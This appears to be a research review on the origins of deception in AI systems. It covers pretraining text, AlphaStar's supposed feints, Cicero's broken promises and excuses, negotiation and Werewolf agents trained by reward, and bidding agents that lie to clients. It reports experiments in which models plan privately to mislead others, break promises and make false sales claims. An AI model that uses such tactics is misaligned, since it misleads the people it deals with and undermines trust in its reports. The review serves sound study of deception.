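The unfiltered model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, and the filtered model 31 per cent. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised the unfiltered model's rate to 51 per cent, while adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. The rise is unimpressive, since choosing at random would give 50 per cent. It also disappeared on questions the added documents had not covered, where the rate was 40 per cent with or without the stories of bad behaviour. The fall is much more convincing, and on the uncovered questions the rate was 6 per cent.

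Part of the effect survived post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When told in the system prompt to behave well, the model trained on the good stories chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on the bad stories also behaved better than the unfiltered one, so the text's effect before post-training doesn't reliably predict its effect afterwards.

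OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on roughly 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad stories, then trained it to reason. The expected difference appeared on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but it was smaller. It mostly disappeared in more realistic tests, including one built from ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception.

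Both experiments concern what a model expects of AI systems. Tice and colleagues' filter left examples of people lying in the corpus, so their experiment can't show whether models learn alibis from those examples.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied what a model reads about people. They further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished model, on about 12,000 synthetic documents each. In one set of documents, people mostly use AI assistants to exploit others, for example by leaving out contrary evidence to mislead funders. In another set, the same kinds of people use the assistants for the same tasks, but to help others.

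They then put one of these models into a fishing game with four copies of the original model. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can fish forever if each takes 10 tons a month. The model given text about exploiters took 23 tons on average in the first month, and all 15 groups ran out of fish within the year. With the model given text about helpful people, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

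In every run, the first model's private notes for the first month contained a plan to mislead the others. Once it had made a promise about its catch, it broke the promise in 82 per cent of the months that followed. In one run it privately chose a catch just over the agreed limit because the excess "can be easily explained away", and then told the others that it "didn't mean to throw everything off balance".

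Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on the stories of misbehaving AI from Tice and colleagues. It hardly ever planned to mislead anyone, and 5 of its 15 groups survived. When Kumar and colleagues rewrote the documents about exploiters to leave out how the AI assistants behaved, the plans to mislead remained. This suggests that the deception in this experiment came from descriptions of dishonest people rather than dishonest machines.

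This is the best causal evidence that text about human conduct can make a model deceive, but it doesn't show how. The documents may have supplied tactics, or they may have led the model to expect cheating everywhere and so use tactics it already had. Another language model wrote the documents, and the model that read them had already finished its normal training, so the result gives little evidence of what ordinary human text does during pretraining.

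Later training can also change how much a model deceives, even when the new data contains no stories about liars. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to mathematics problems. On a test of whether the model states facts honestly under pressure, it scored 57 after training on correct answers and 34 after training on wrong ones. Training on wrong medical answers or insecure code had similar effects on most tests, but training on wrong mathematics answers didn't reduce honesty on a related test about disinformation.

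A small amount of later training can outweigh a large amount of earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter when they choose ships for trading runs. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both the charter and simple profit-seeking, the model followed the charter in 90 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The experiment was about motives in general, but it gives a reason not to assume that a model's deceptive habits come from the bulk of its training text.

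These studies only partly separate the influence of text from that of later training. They show that either can change how often a model deceives, but not where it first got a particular excuse or false promise, since every model studied had been trained on text containing plenty of human lies.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) points to a concrete example of such lies in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. About 0.16 per cent of it is emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud. This doesn't show that any model learned to deceive from the emails. Developers could remove them and retrain fairly easily, but novels, court reports and history books also describe swindlers, and a model trained without those would learn much less about people.

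Writing about AI is easier to remove from training data than accounts of human deception. Talkie, a language model The Decoder covered in 2026, was initially trained only on text written before 1931, which still contains such accounts. If Talkie lied to reach a goal as current models do, modern writing about deceptive AI could not be the explanation, provided that its later chatbot training had not introduced such writing.

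## Where did AlphaStar's feints and Cicero's lies come from?

AlphaStar, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II, is the usual example of a machine that learned to feint, and Cicero of one that learned to lie. Both began by imitating people and then improved through self-play, so their tactics could have come from either. However, there is little evidence that AlphaStar feinted.

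### The evidence that AlphaStar feinted

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A "fog of war" hides every part of the map that a player's own units can't see, so a player who spots troops approaching one base can't tell whether a larger force is heading for another.

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's game data show it sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. They cite Kelsey Piper's 2019 Vox article, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*. They add that such abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players, a figure they cite from Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues' paper on AlphaStar, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

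The two sources describe different versions of AlphaStar. Piper's article appeared in January 2019, when DeepMind presented the matches that AlphaStar had played against two professionals the month before. Vinyals and colleagues call the program in those matches a "different, preliminary version". It didn't have to move a camera around the map, it could act more often than the later version, and it played only one of the game's three races on a single map. The version that outranked 99.8 per cent of players came later. Even if the first version feinted, that doesn't show that the later one did, let alone that feints explain its rank.

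DeepMind's account of the early matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes no feint. It does describe how the agents' strategies changed during training, from risky quick attacks to others such as building extra workers or sacrificing two Oracles (flying units) to disrupt the opponent's economy. The Oracle attack is the closest of these to a diversion, but it works through the damage it does, whatever the opponent believes about the main army. The paper by Vinyals and colleagues doesn't mention feints either.

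A human player made the clearest recorded diversion of this period. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the two professionals, lost all five of his match games but won a later exhibition game against a prototype. In that game, according to The Escapist, AlphaStar's large army was marching on MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. The whole army turned back to deal with them, though they posed no serious threat. MaNa withdrew the units, then sent them back when the army set out again.

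AlphaStar may well have feinted, but one news article isn't enough to support a claim about what it learned. People often feint in StarCraft, and a program that copied them and then trained to win could easily do it too. DeepMind published the replays of all 11 games against the professionals, and Vinyals and colleagues published those of the later agent's online games, so anyone who can read the replays can look for feints.

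### Four ways a feint could have entered AlphaStar

Suppose that the later agent did feint. Its training gave human games three chances to influence it, and self-play a fourth.

AlphaStar first learned by imitation. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Before any self-play, the network outranked about 84 per cent of human players. If the recorded players feinted, it could easily have learned to feint from them.

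AlphaStar's training also used summaries of the strategies in human games, which the paper calls *z*. Each *z* lists the first 20 buildings and units a player made, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. In part of the later training, the agent received extra reward for following a *z* taken at random from a human game, which kept it trying many different strategies. But *z* records what a player built, not where the units went, so it could hardly have specified a feint. At most it could have led the agent to build an army suited to one.

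The third influence was a KL penalty that pulled the agent towards the imitator throughout reinforcement learning. In October 2019, DeepMind explained that imitation techniques kept AlphaStar from forgetting during training. A penalty like this would help preserve a human feint that had stopped working against the agent's current opponents. It would also make the agent less likely to adopt a feint that no human had tried.

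Self-play took the form of a league, which produced almost 900 different players in 44 days. The main agents spent about a third of their games against current agents and most of the rest against earlier members of the league, with a preference for those they found hard to beat. The chance of meeting an earlier opponent was proportional to

(1 − win rate against that opponent)^*p*,

where *p* sets how strong the preference is. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

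A league like this could plausibly produce a feint. If a main agent always sent its whole army to meet the nearest threat, as the prototype did against MaNa, an exploiter could learn to beat it with distractions. The main agent would then meet that exploiter often, learn to ignore the distractions, and perhaps learn to use them. But an exploiter that discovered a feint this way would have started out as an imitator of people. The exploiters that targeted the main agents went back to the imitator's settings each time a copy of them joined the league, and those that targeted the whole league did so a quarter of the time.

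### AlphaStar without the human games

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data added to AlphaStar's strength. They trained several smaller versions and rated them in Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They set zero at the rating of a bot that never acts.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
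| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and *z* | 1,540 |

Human data was essential to AlphaStar's strength under these conditions. The game's built-in Very Easy bot scored 418, so the version without human data hardly learned to play. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that knows how to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and that random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

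The middle of the table is more surprising. Self-play that started from the imitator gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the KL penalty, which constantly pulled the agent back towards human play, gained another 380.

The table doesn't show whether AlphaStar's feints came from the human games or from the league. Elo measures how often an agent wins, whatever tactics it uses. An agent that can't assemble an army can't feint with one, so the first row doesn't show what a competent self-taught player would do. These runs were also much shorter than the real training, and they used a single map, one match-up between two players of the same race, and no exploiters, which are the agents most likely to find a trick.

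### A program that had nobody to copy

Mastering a war game with hidden territory doesn't always require human examples, as an agent for a simpler game, Generals.io, shows. Each player expands an army across a grid and tries to capture the opposing general. Players see only their own cells and adjacent cells, plus a scoreboard of everyone's total army and land. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the two-player version from scratch. It always played against its current self, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

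The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played on the game's public ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The designers still faced the problem that caused the version of AlphaStar without human data to fail. On a full-size map, an agent that moves at random rarely captures the enemy general, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by first placing the two generals only two to six cells apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60 per cent of its test games against a random opponent, they moved the generals further apart, until the distance matched the real game's. So people designed the agent's training sequence, but they didn't show it any moves. The game's small size also helps. A player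 on the largest map has at most 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761 actions at each step, compared with about 10²⁶ in StarCraft II.

Straka and colleagues say that the game lends itself to deception, since a feint towards one flank can hide a real attack elsewhere. They don't measure whether their agent does this, but its replays are public. If someone found feints in them, imitation could not explain them, and the agent would be a much better example of self-taught feinting than AlphaStar.

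An earlier program for the same game, zero v3, did begin by imitating expert replays. Comparing how often the two feint would be hard to interpret, because they also differ in network design, rewards, training opponents and strength. The newer agent beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

### How Cicero chose its words

Cicero's false statements are easy to find in the transcripts, but their source is harder to identify because two quite different components contributed to each message. Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a dialogue model, which wrote the messages, with a planner, which chose the moves.

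The dialogue model was a language model that learned only by imitation, first from internet text and then from almost 13 million messages that people had sent in about 40,000 online games. Self-play improved the planner but involved no conversation, so winning or losing a game never changed how likely the dialogue model was to write any given sentence.

The planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It treated players as trying to do well while still behaving roughly as people do, which means choosing a policy that maximizes

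expected score − λ × KL(policy, human-like policy).

The human-like policy came from imitating recorded games, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to that policy. Cicero then searched for a good reply to the moves it predicted for the other players.

Under this formula, the probability of a move is proportional to its human probability multiplied by e^(score/λ). Suppose that people in some position attack their ally 10 per cent of the time, that attacking scores 0.1 higher than keeping the peace, and that λ is 0.05. The odds of an attack rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which brings its probability to 45 per cent. If people attacked in only one such position in a thousand, the same advantage would raise the probability to just 0.7 per cent. When a planner of this kind predicts or chooses a betrayal, both the human games and the calculated gain have contributed.

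Intents connected Cicero's planner to its dialogue model. An intent is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. Bakhtin and colleagues had labelled each human message with the moves it implied, so the dialogue model learned to write text that fit a given set of moves. During a game, the planner supplied the moves and the dialogue model wrote a message to match.

Cicero then filtered its candidate messages. Some filters removed nonsense, such as statements that contradicted the board, and messages that didn't fit the intent. Another used the planner to estimate how a message would change the other players' moves, and removed messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects. For example, warning a neighbour of a coming attack would fit the intent but ruin the attack. The filter could therefore make Cicero conceal its plans even if the dialogue model never proposed a lie.

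### Three deceptions and their likely sources

Meta presented Cicero as honest. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, wrote that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take" and that its design kept it from ever intentionally backstabbing. Park and colleagues reply that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to keep it. They found violations of both requirements in Cicero's game records.

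Park and colleagues give an example of an insincere promise from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

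England ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero, but the transcript is weaker evidence of a plan to deceive than it appears. The dialogue model wrote both the agreement with Germany and the promise to England, and the planner recalculated its moves as the conversations went on, so its plan at the moment of the promise may not have included the attack. The promise was also conditional, whereas an intent is a list of moves without conditions. The dialogue model could have produced an offer of protection that people often make, without basing it on any particular move. The intent behind that message would settle whether Cicero lied. If that intent contained an order against England, the promise was a lie in the strict sense, and Lewis's description was wrong.

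In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. When that player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

The attack was a move, so it came from the planner. The earlier agreement may have been sincere, because Lewis's claim covers only what Cicero planned when it sent a message, and the planner could change that plan on later turns. Lewis can therefore be right about this case, and so can Park and colleagues. Even if Cicero plans to keep each promise when it makes it, it is still a treacherous ally if it breaks the promise as soon as it finds a better move.

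Cicero's explanation to Russia probably came from the human messages. Diplomacy players who betray someone often say that they feared being betrayed first. The explanation might have been true, since the planner predicted Russia's moves. But the dialogue model received only moves through the intents, not the reasons for them, so if the explanation was accurate, that may have been luck.

Of the three, the excuse about the girlfriend can be traced most clearly to human data. Being on the phone isn't a move in Diplomacy, so the excuse could not have come from an intent, and it is an exception to Lewis's "all". Meta had tried to prevent lies by training Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but game records show only whether a player made a promised move, not whether a player was really on the phone. The human data does contain small talk. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan,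 Gu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few messages in Diplomacy have nothing to do with the game.

Park and colleagues attribute the excuse to Cicero's goal of winning through trust. Cicero's design makes this explanation less likely than it sounds. The dialogue model was never rewarded for being trusted, so a message's effect on the game could matter only at the filtering stage. The filters could only remove harmful excuses, so they couldn't have led the model to generate a useful one.

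### How much Cicero deceives

We can't tell from a few striking transcripts how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between Cicero and human players, with more than 200 hours of human play. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, reports that Cicero won 20 of them and that the players exchanged over 27,000 messages.

To look for broken commitments, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that translated each message into a structured description of the moves the sender announced or agreed to. A commitment counted as broken if the move was missing from the sender's final orders. The human players also marked which of their own messages were lies. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared each player's first plan with the final orders and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the player switched to it.

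By these measures, Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, and it relied more on good moves than on alliances. This corrects the picture of Cicero as an expert liar, but it is compatible with Cicero having lied, because people lie often in this game.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The study counts a broken commitment as deception even if it was an honest mistake or a change of plan that the player forgot to mention, because it still misleads the listener. The translation program also missed things. Of the 4,466 messages about moves that people annotated to train it, only 598 gave every detail, and the rest left out details such as which unit would move. Lee adds that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI, so part of the human total was a reaction to playing against a machine.

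A separate experiment tested whether talking helped Cicero. Seven copies of Cicero played each other in 180 games, and only three of them could send messages. In a third of the games their messages were normal, in another third only messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old human games.

Cicero did best when only messages about moves got through, gaining 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than with random messages. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect may be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. If conversation hardly affects the result, choosing lies well gains little, and most of Cicero's falsehoods are more likely to be copied phrases than winning tactics. But the copies of Cicero in this test were talking mainly to each other, and Cicero doesn't respond much to what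 others say, so a false promise that has no effect on another copy may still fool a person.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee that what Cicero says "is things a Diplomacy player has said before" and doesn't reflect what it is doing. This claim is stronger than the measurements support, and it directly contradicts Lewis. It fits the girlfriend excuse, and it would fit the promise to England if Cicero wasn't planning an attack at the time. The truth is probably somewhere between May's account and Lewis's, since the intents partly connected many messages to the planned moves.

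### How to trace a tactic to its source

The most direct test of whether a tactic came from human data is to remove that data and train the agent again. AlphaStar shows how this can fail, since we can't study the tactics of an agent that never learns to play. A better test would remove only the games that contain feints. Researchers should also train a second agent with the same number of ordinary games removed instead, to check that the amount of data isn't what matters. For Cicero, they could delete every message in which a player excuses an absence, retrain the dialogue model, and ask it again where it has been.

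A KL penalty complicates this test. Suppose feinting is worthwhile in 20 per cent of suitable positions. If the imitator already feints in 5 per cent of them, a rise to 20 per cent gives KL(policy, imitator) a value of about 0.14. If the researchers have removed the feints and the imitator's rate is 0.1 per cent, a rise to 20 per cent gives about 0.88, more than six times as much. The agent might then fail to feint because of the penalty, rather than because self-play couldn't find the tactic. Repeating the experiment with a weaker penalty would help distinguish these explanations.

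Human data can also shape a tactic without supplying any actions to copy. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) propose starting some self-play games from positions that skilled players reached mid-game, then letting the agent choose its own moves. They show that this speeds up learning in games where an agent would rarely reach the interesting positions by itself, but can also change the strategy the agent learns.

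In Kuhn poker, for example, a bet against a queen is a bluff one time in four at equilibrium, which leaves the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. If half of the bets that the opponent faces in training come from records of people who bet only kings, the chance of a bluff falls to one in eight. Calling then averages 1/8 × 2 − 7/8 × 2 = −1.5 chips, while folding loses only 1, so the opponent learns to fold. That makes bluffing more profitable, so the agent would learn to bluff more even though the recorded players were timid. Lanier and colleagues largely fix the problem by telling the agent whether a game began normally or from a recorded position.

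An easier test is to search the records for precedents. Someone could define a feint in StarCraft as a small force that approaches one base, draws the defending army there and withdraws, while the main force attacks elsewhere. A program could then count such sequences in the 971,000 human games, which are public, and in AlphaStar's own. Finding precedents for Cicero's excuses would require searching private messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) warn in the supplement to the Cicero paper that these messages may contain personal information.

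Finding a human precedent for a tactic shows that the agent could have copied it, but not that it did. Pluribus stopped limping without having seen a professional avoid it, even though many professionals do. Finding no precedent is stronger evidence about the tactic's origin, although the agent could still have combined two human habits into something no human had done.

Comparing checkpoints, copies of an agent saved at different stages of training, shows when a tactic appeared. Vinyals and colleagues tested three checkpoints online: the imitator, the agent after 27 days in the league, and the final agent after 44. If the imitator already feints and the final agent feints more often, the feint came from human games and league training reinforced it. If only the later agents feint, the league is the more likely source.

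The number of games limits how sure we can be. The imitator played 30 games with each of the three races. If it feinted in one game out of 20, the chance of seeing no feint would be 21 per cent (0.95³⁰) in the 30 games with one race and 1 per cent in all 90. The imitator also faced weaker opponents than the final agent did, and they may have given it different opportunities. Researchers could avoid this by running all three networks on the same recorded positions and comparing the probability that each one gives to the opening move of a feint.

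The same idea can be tested more precisely in Cicero, because its developers could change one component without changing the other. They could return to the moment before the promise to England and have the dialogue model write its message many times, first with an intent that includes an attack on England and then with one that includes a peaceful move instead. If the promise appears equally often with both intents, it is a stock phrase that doesn't depend on the plan. If it appears mainly with the attack, the dialogue model has learned from human players to reassure a victim. If it becomes common only after the filter removes messages that reveal the attack, the planner selected the lie from messages the dialogue model wrote.

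## What happens when a language model then learns from competition?

A language model has already learned many deceptive tactics from human text before it competes in any game. Competition can make it use some of them more often and teach it when to use them. It might also produce tactics that no human text contained. There is good evidence that reward changes how often and how well language models mislead others, but the main studies don't show that competition produced a new tactic.

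### Negotiators that feigned interest

In the best-known early case, *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained small neural networks to negotiate in English with a partner over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, totaling 10 points for the whole collection. If the two sides recorded different deals at the end, both scored zero.

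The networks first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people hired online, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. To improve them, Lewis and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a network negotiated with a copy of the imitator and training made its messages more likely if they led to a good score. They also tried a form of search, in which the network drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

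With both improvements, the network beat the imitator by an average of 8.3 points to 4.2. It also beat people by 4.6 to 4.2, whereas the imitator had lost to them by 4.7 to 5.8. The improved network won because people scored less against it, since its own score was no higher than the imitator's. It bargained so stubbornly that only 57 per cent of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 76.5 per cent for the imitator.

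Lewis and colleagues also noticed that their networks sometimes feigned interest in an item to give it up later. In one example, two hats were worth five points each to the network and everything else was worth nothing. The network first offered the human the ball in return for everything else, including four books. When the human refused, it offered to take only the hats. The human agreed, and the network got all 10 points for what looked like a concession. The opening offer was a bluff rather than a lie, because it made the books look valuable without stating anything false.

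Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", but their evidence is weak. They mention numerous cases but give no count, and they don't say how often the imitator opened the same way. An agent loses nothing by asking for books it doesn't value, so a network that had merely learned to ask for more would produce the same conversation.

The tactic could also have come from people, who sometimes misstate what an item is worth to them in this game. In the example above, the human said that the ball would bring them nothing, although it was worth two points to them. Lewis and colleagues remark that the people in their data were generally honest, so an imitator should rarely deceive, but search can select a tactic that the imitator drafts only occasionally. If 5 per cent of the imitator's drafts open with the tactic, a set of ten drafts will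 include at least one such opening about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A clumsier habit shows more clearly how the two sources can combine. The networks often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human conversations such words usually came near the end, and partners rarely kept bargaining afterwards. The networks learned the words from people, and reward and search then favoured them as a way to get an offer accepted.

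### How reward pulls language away from English

A reward for points doesn't depend on whether words keep their English meanings, so two networks that train together can drift into a private code. If one starts writing "ball ball ball" to ask for three balls and the other learns to respond correctly, training reinforces the phrase.

When Lewis and colleagues updated both networks, the language drifted away from human usage. So they updated only one and kept the other fixed so that it continued to imitate people. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also updated the network they were training once on the human conversations. The language still drifted a little, and the network became slightly worse at predicting what people wrote.

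These measures probably limit deception too, since the human conversations pull the network back towards mostly honest messages. However, the network can learn to exploit a fixed partner's particular habits. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found this on the same task with modern language models. One model reached a deal in 90 per cent of negotiations with its fixed training partner, but in only 56 per cent with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained two separate models against each other, with a KL penalty to keep each close to its starting point.

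The researchers didn't measure deception in this task, but they did check for unsupported claims in another, selling cars by telephone. The sales models first learned from real calls, then were rewarded mainly for persuading a simulated customer to accept further contact on WeChat, a messaging app. When both sides trained together, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 2.5 to 8.5 per cent in the larger sales model and from 10.3 to 28.6 per cent in the smaller one.

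Both models also succeeded more often, but the false claims may not be the reason. Some may be errors that did not help persuade the customer. Another version of the smaller model, which trained against a fixed partner, succeeded with 37 per cent of customers instead of 5 per cent while making slightly fewer unsupported claims than before.

### Choosing among lies in Werewolf

Hidden-role games test deception more directly, because some players can hardly win without it. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two werewolves kill someone each night, and by day everyone debates and votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers' side includes a Seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player.

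In their design, a language model first guesses who holds which role and then proposes three different statements. A much smaller network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one. In training, it plays against earlier versions of itself and against language-model agents with set styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. It gains 100 points for a win and loses 100 for a defeat, with small extra rewards along the way. For example, the werewolves get five points when the group votes out an innocent player.

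The small network can only choose among the language model's three proposals. Suppose each proposal independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a false claim to be the Seer. At least one of the three will then contain the claim 27 per cent of the time, so the network can raise the rate of false claims from 10 to at most 27 per cent. It can also choose false claims when they are most useful.

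Xu and colleagues describe two advanced tactics. In one, a werewolf who speaks last notices that nobody has claimed to be the Seer, so it claims the role and accuses an innocent player. In the other, a werewolf tries to look innocent by voting against its own partner, whom the others already suspect. Xu and colleagues call these behaviours emergent and point out that they used no records of human games. But the language model that produced both ideas, and the reasoning behind them, had learned from human text. Pretending to be the Seer is a standard move for human werewolves.

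Selection made the agents better werewolves. When one agent played with six copies of the full system, it won 61 per cent of its games as a werewolf if the language model made every choice, 66 per cent if the trained network chose only votes and night actions, and 70 per cent if the network also chose statements. About half of the gain therefore came from choosing better statements, although uncertainties of three to five points make this a rough estimate. Playing with six people, the full agent won 67 per cent of its games as a werewolf, about the same as a human in that role (66 per cent).

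Having a wider range of statements to choose from also helped. Xu and colleagues built a rival agent, inspired by Cicero, that chose from 13 fixed instructions such as "claim to be a Seer", and it did worse than the full system. For example, when other players accused its fellow werewolf, none of the instructions reliably made it defend its partner, change the subject or join in the accusation.

### Training the language model itself

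Updating the language model's weights removes the limit on selection. Suppose a model makes a certain false claim 1 per cent of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5. After ten updates, it will make the claim 37 per cent of the time. Training could also join familiar steps into a sequence that no person has written, so it could in principle invent a tactic.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by having it play every role in Werewolf. The reward for each player depended on which side won and was lower if that player was eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent.

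Jiang and colleagues also found that werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59 per cent of interactions, compared with 35 per cent for those eliminated earlier. For manipulating votes, the figures were 43 and 26 per cent. This suggests that deception helps a werewolf survive, but not that training made the model more deceptive, because the same gap might have existed before training. Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract that these social skills can emerge "without human supervision", yet the Werewolf training began with games played by human experts.

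The model also needed constant checks to keep its language sensible. One side always wins, so rewarding wins can reinforce nonsense if the winners happened to write it. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, check whether each message was natural and coherent, and withheld the reward from messages that failed. Without such measures, training easily collapsed.

Winning can be too vague a signal for a model to learn from, even when its language doesn't degrade. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for their side's result in six hidden-role games, and the models didn't reliably improve. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38.

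Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models for a specific deception in the game One Night Werewolf, where a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf's side wins. A model playing the Minion earned a reward when the other players voted for an innocent player of its choice. The share of votes for the chosen target rose for all five models they trained, by between 2.1 and 28.7 per cent. One of the models was trained four separate times and improved each time, by between 7 and 26 per cent.

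This is better evidence that reward can strengthen deception than the survival figures are, because Zhang and colleagues tracked the deception's effect on other players (also language models) throughout training. But they measured where the votes went, not what kinds of argument the Minion used, so it may have found new ways to cast suspicion or made familiar accusations more often and at greater length.

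### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change an agent without changing its model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that bid for jobs and then rewrote their own text instructions. The models' weights stayed the same, so any lie an agent told was one its model could already produce.

In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say, and neither bidder can meet both requirements, so both have a reason to lie.

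The language model GPT-4o plays the client and also audits the session by comparing each statement with the bidder's true profile. Ying and colleagues calculate three measures from the audit. The deception rate is the share of sessions in which the agent makes at least one false claim. Density is the share of its turns that contain one, and intensity is the number of distinct false claims per session. The auditor's judgements agreed closely with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

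An agent "evolves" only once, by bidding for five rounds, reflecting on what happened and writing itself a new strategy. In the neutral version, the agent has to explain why it won or lost and what it could do better, and the prompt doesn't mention honesty. Ying and colleagues tested six models, both with no instruction about deception and with explicit permission to deceive. The table gives the average over the six.

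| Measure | No instruction, before | No instruction, after | Permission, before | Permission, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | 88% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Density | 48% | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Win rate | 6% | 37% | 7% | 41% |

Before any evolution, and with no instruction about deception, individual models already deceived at rates from 84 to 94 per cent, so competition did not create the deception here. Evolution then increased lying modestly, while wins rose about sixfold. The agents may have learned to tell more useful lies, but they also received feedback from the client, so they may simply have learned what the client wanted to hear about.

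Permission to deceive raised deception density from 48 to 67 per cent before evolution but hardly changed the win rate. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models mistake the quantity of lies for persuasiveness. A simpler explanation is that both bidders had the same permission, and if both lie more, neither gains an advantage. Giving permission to only one bidder would be a better test.

The figures from before evolution also seem inconsistent in two ways. The client is instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the two sides' win rates should add up to 100 per cent. In these sessions they add up to only about 10 per cent, although they do add up to 100 in a separate experiment where the bidders debate over several turns. Each bidder also makes just one statement in these sessions, so the deception rate and the density should be equal, but they are 88 and 48 per cent. Without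 an explanation, the jump in wins is hard to trust. The high rate of lying is more reliable, since it was also at least 80 per cent in the debates.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals can't displace once it is common, but a single rewrite can't establish that. Instructing the agents not to lie did not make them honest. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini made false claims in fewer of its turns when given this instruction, about 40 per cent, but it made more than five false claims per session and won every bid.

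### Rewarding honesty with the same method

Reinforcement learning can also reduce deception if the reward penalises it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on what a listener believes. Their score is

(listener's final error − listener's initial error) / number of messages from the speaker,

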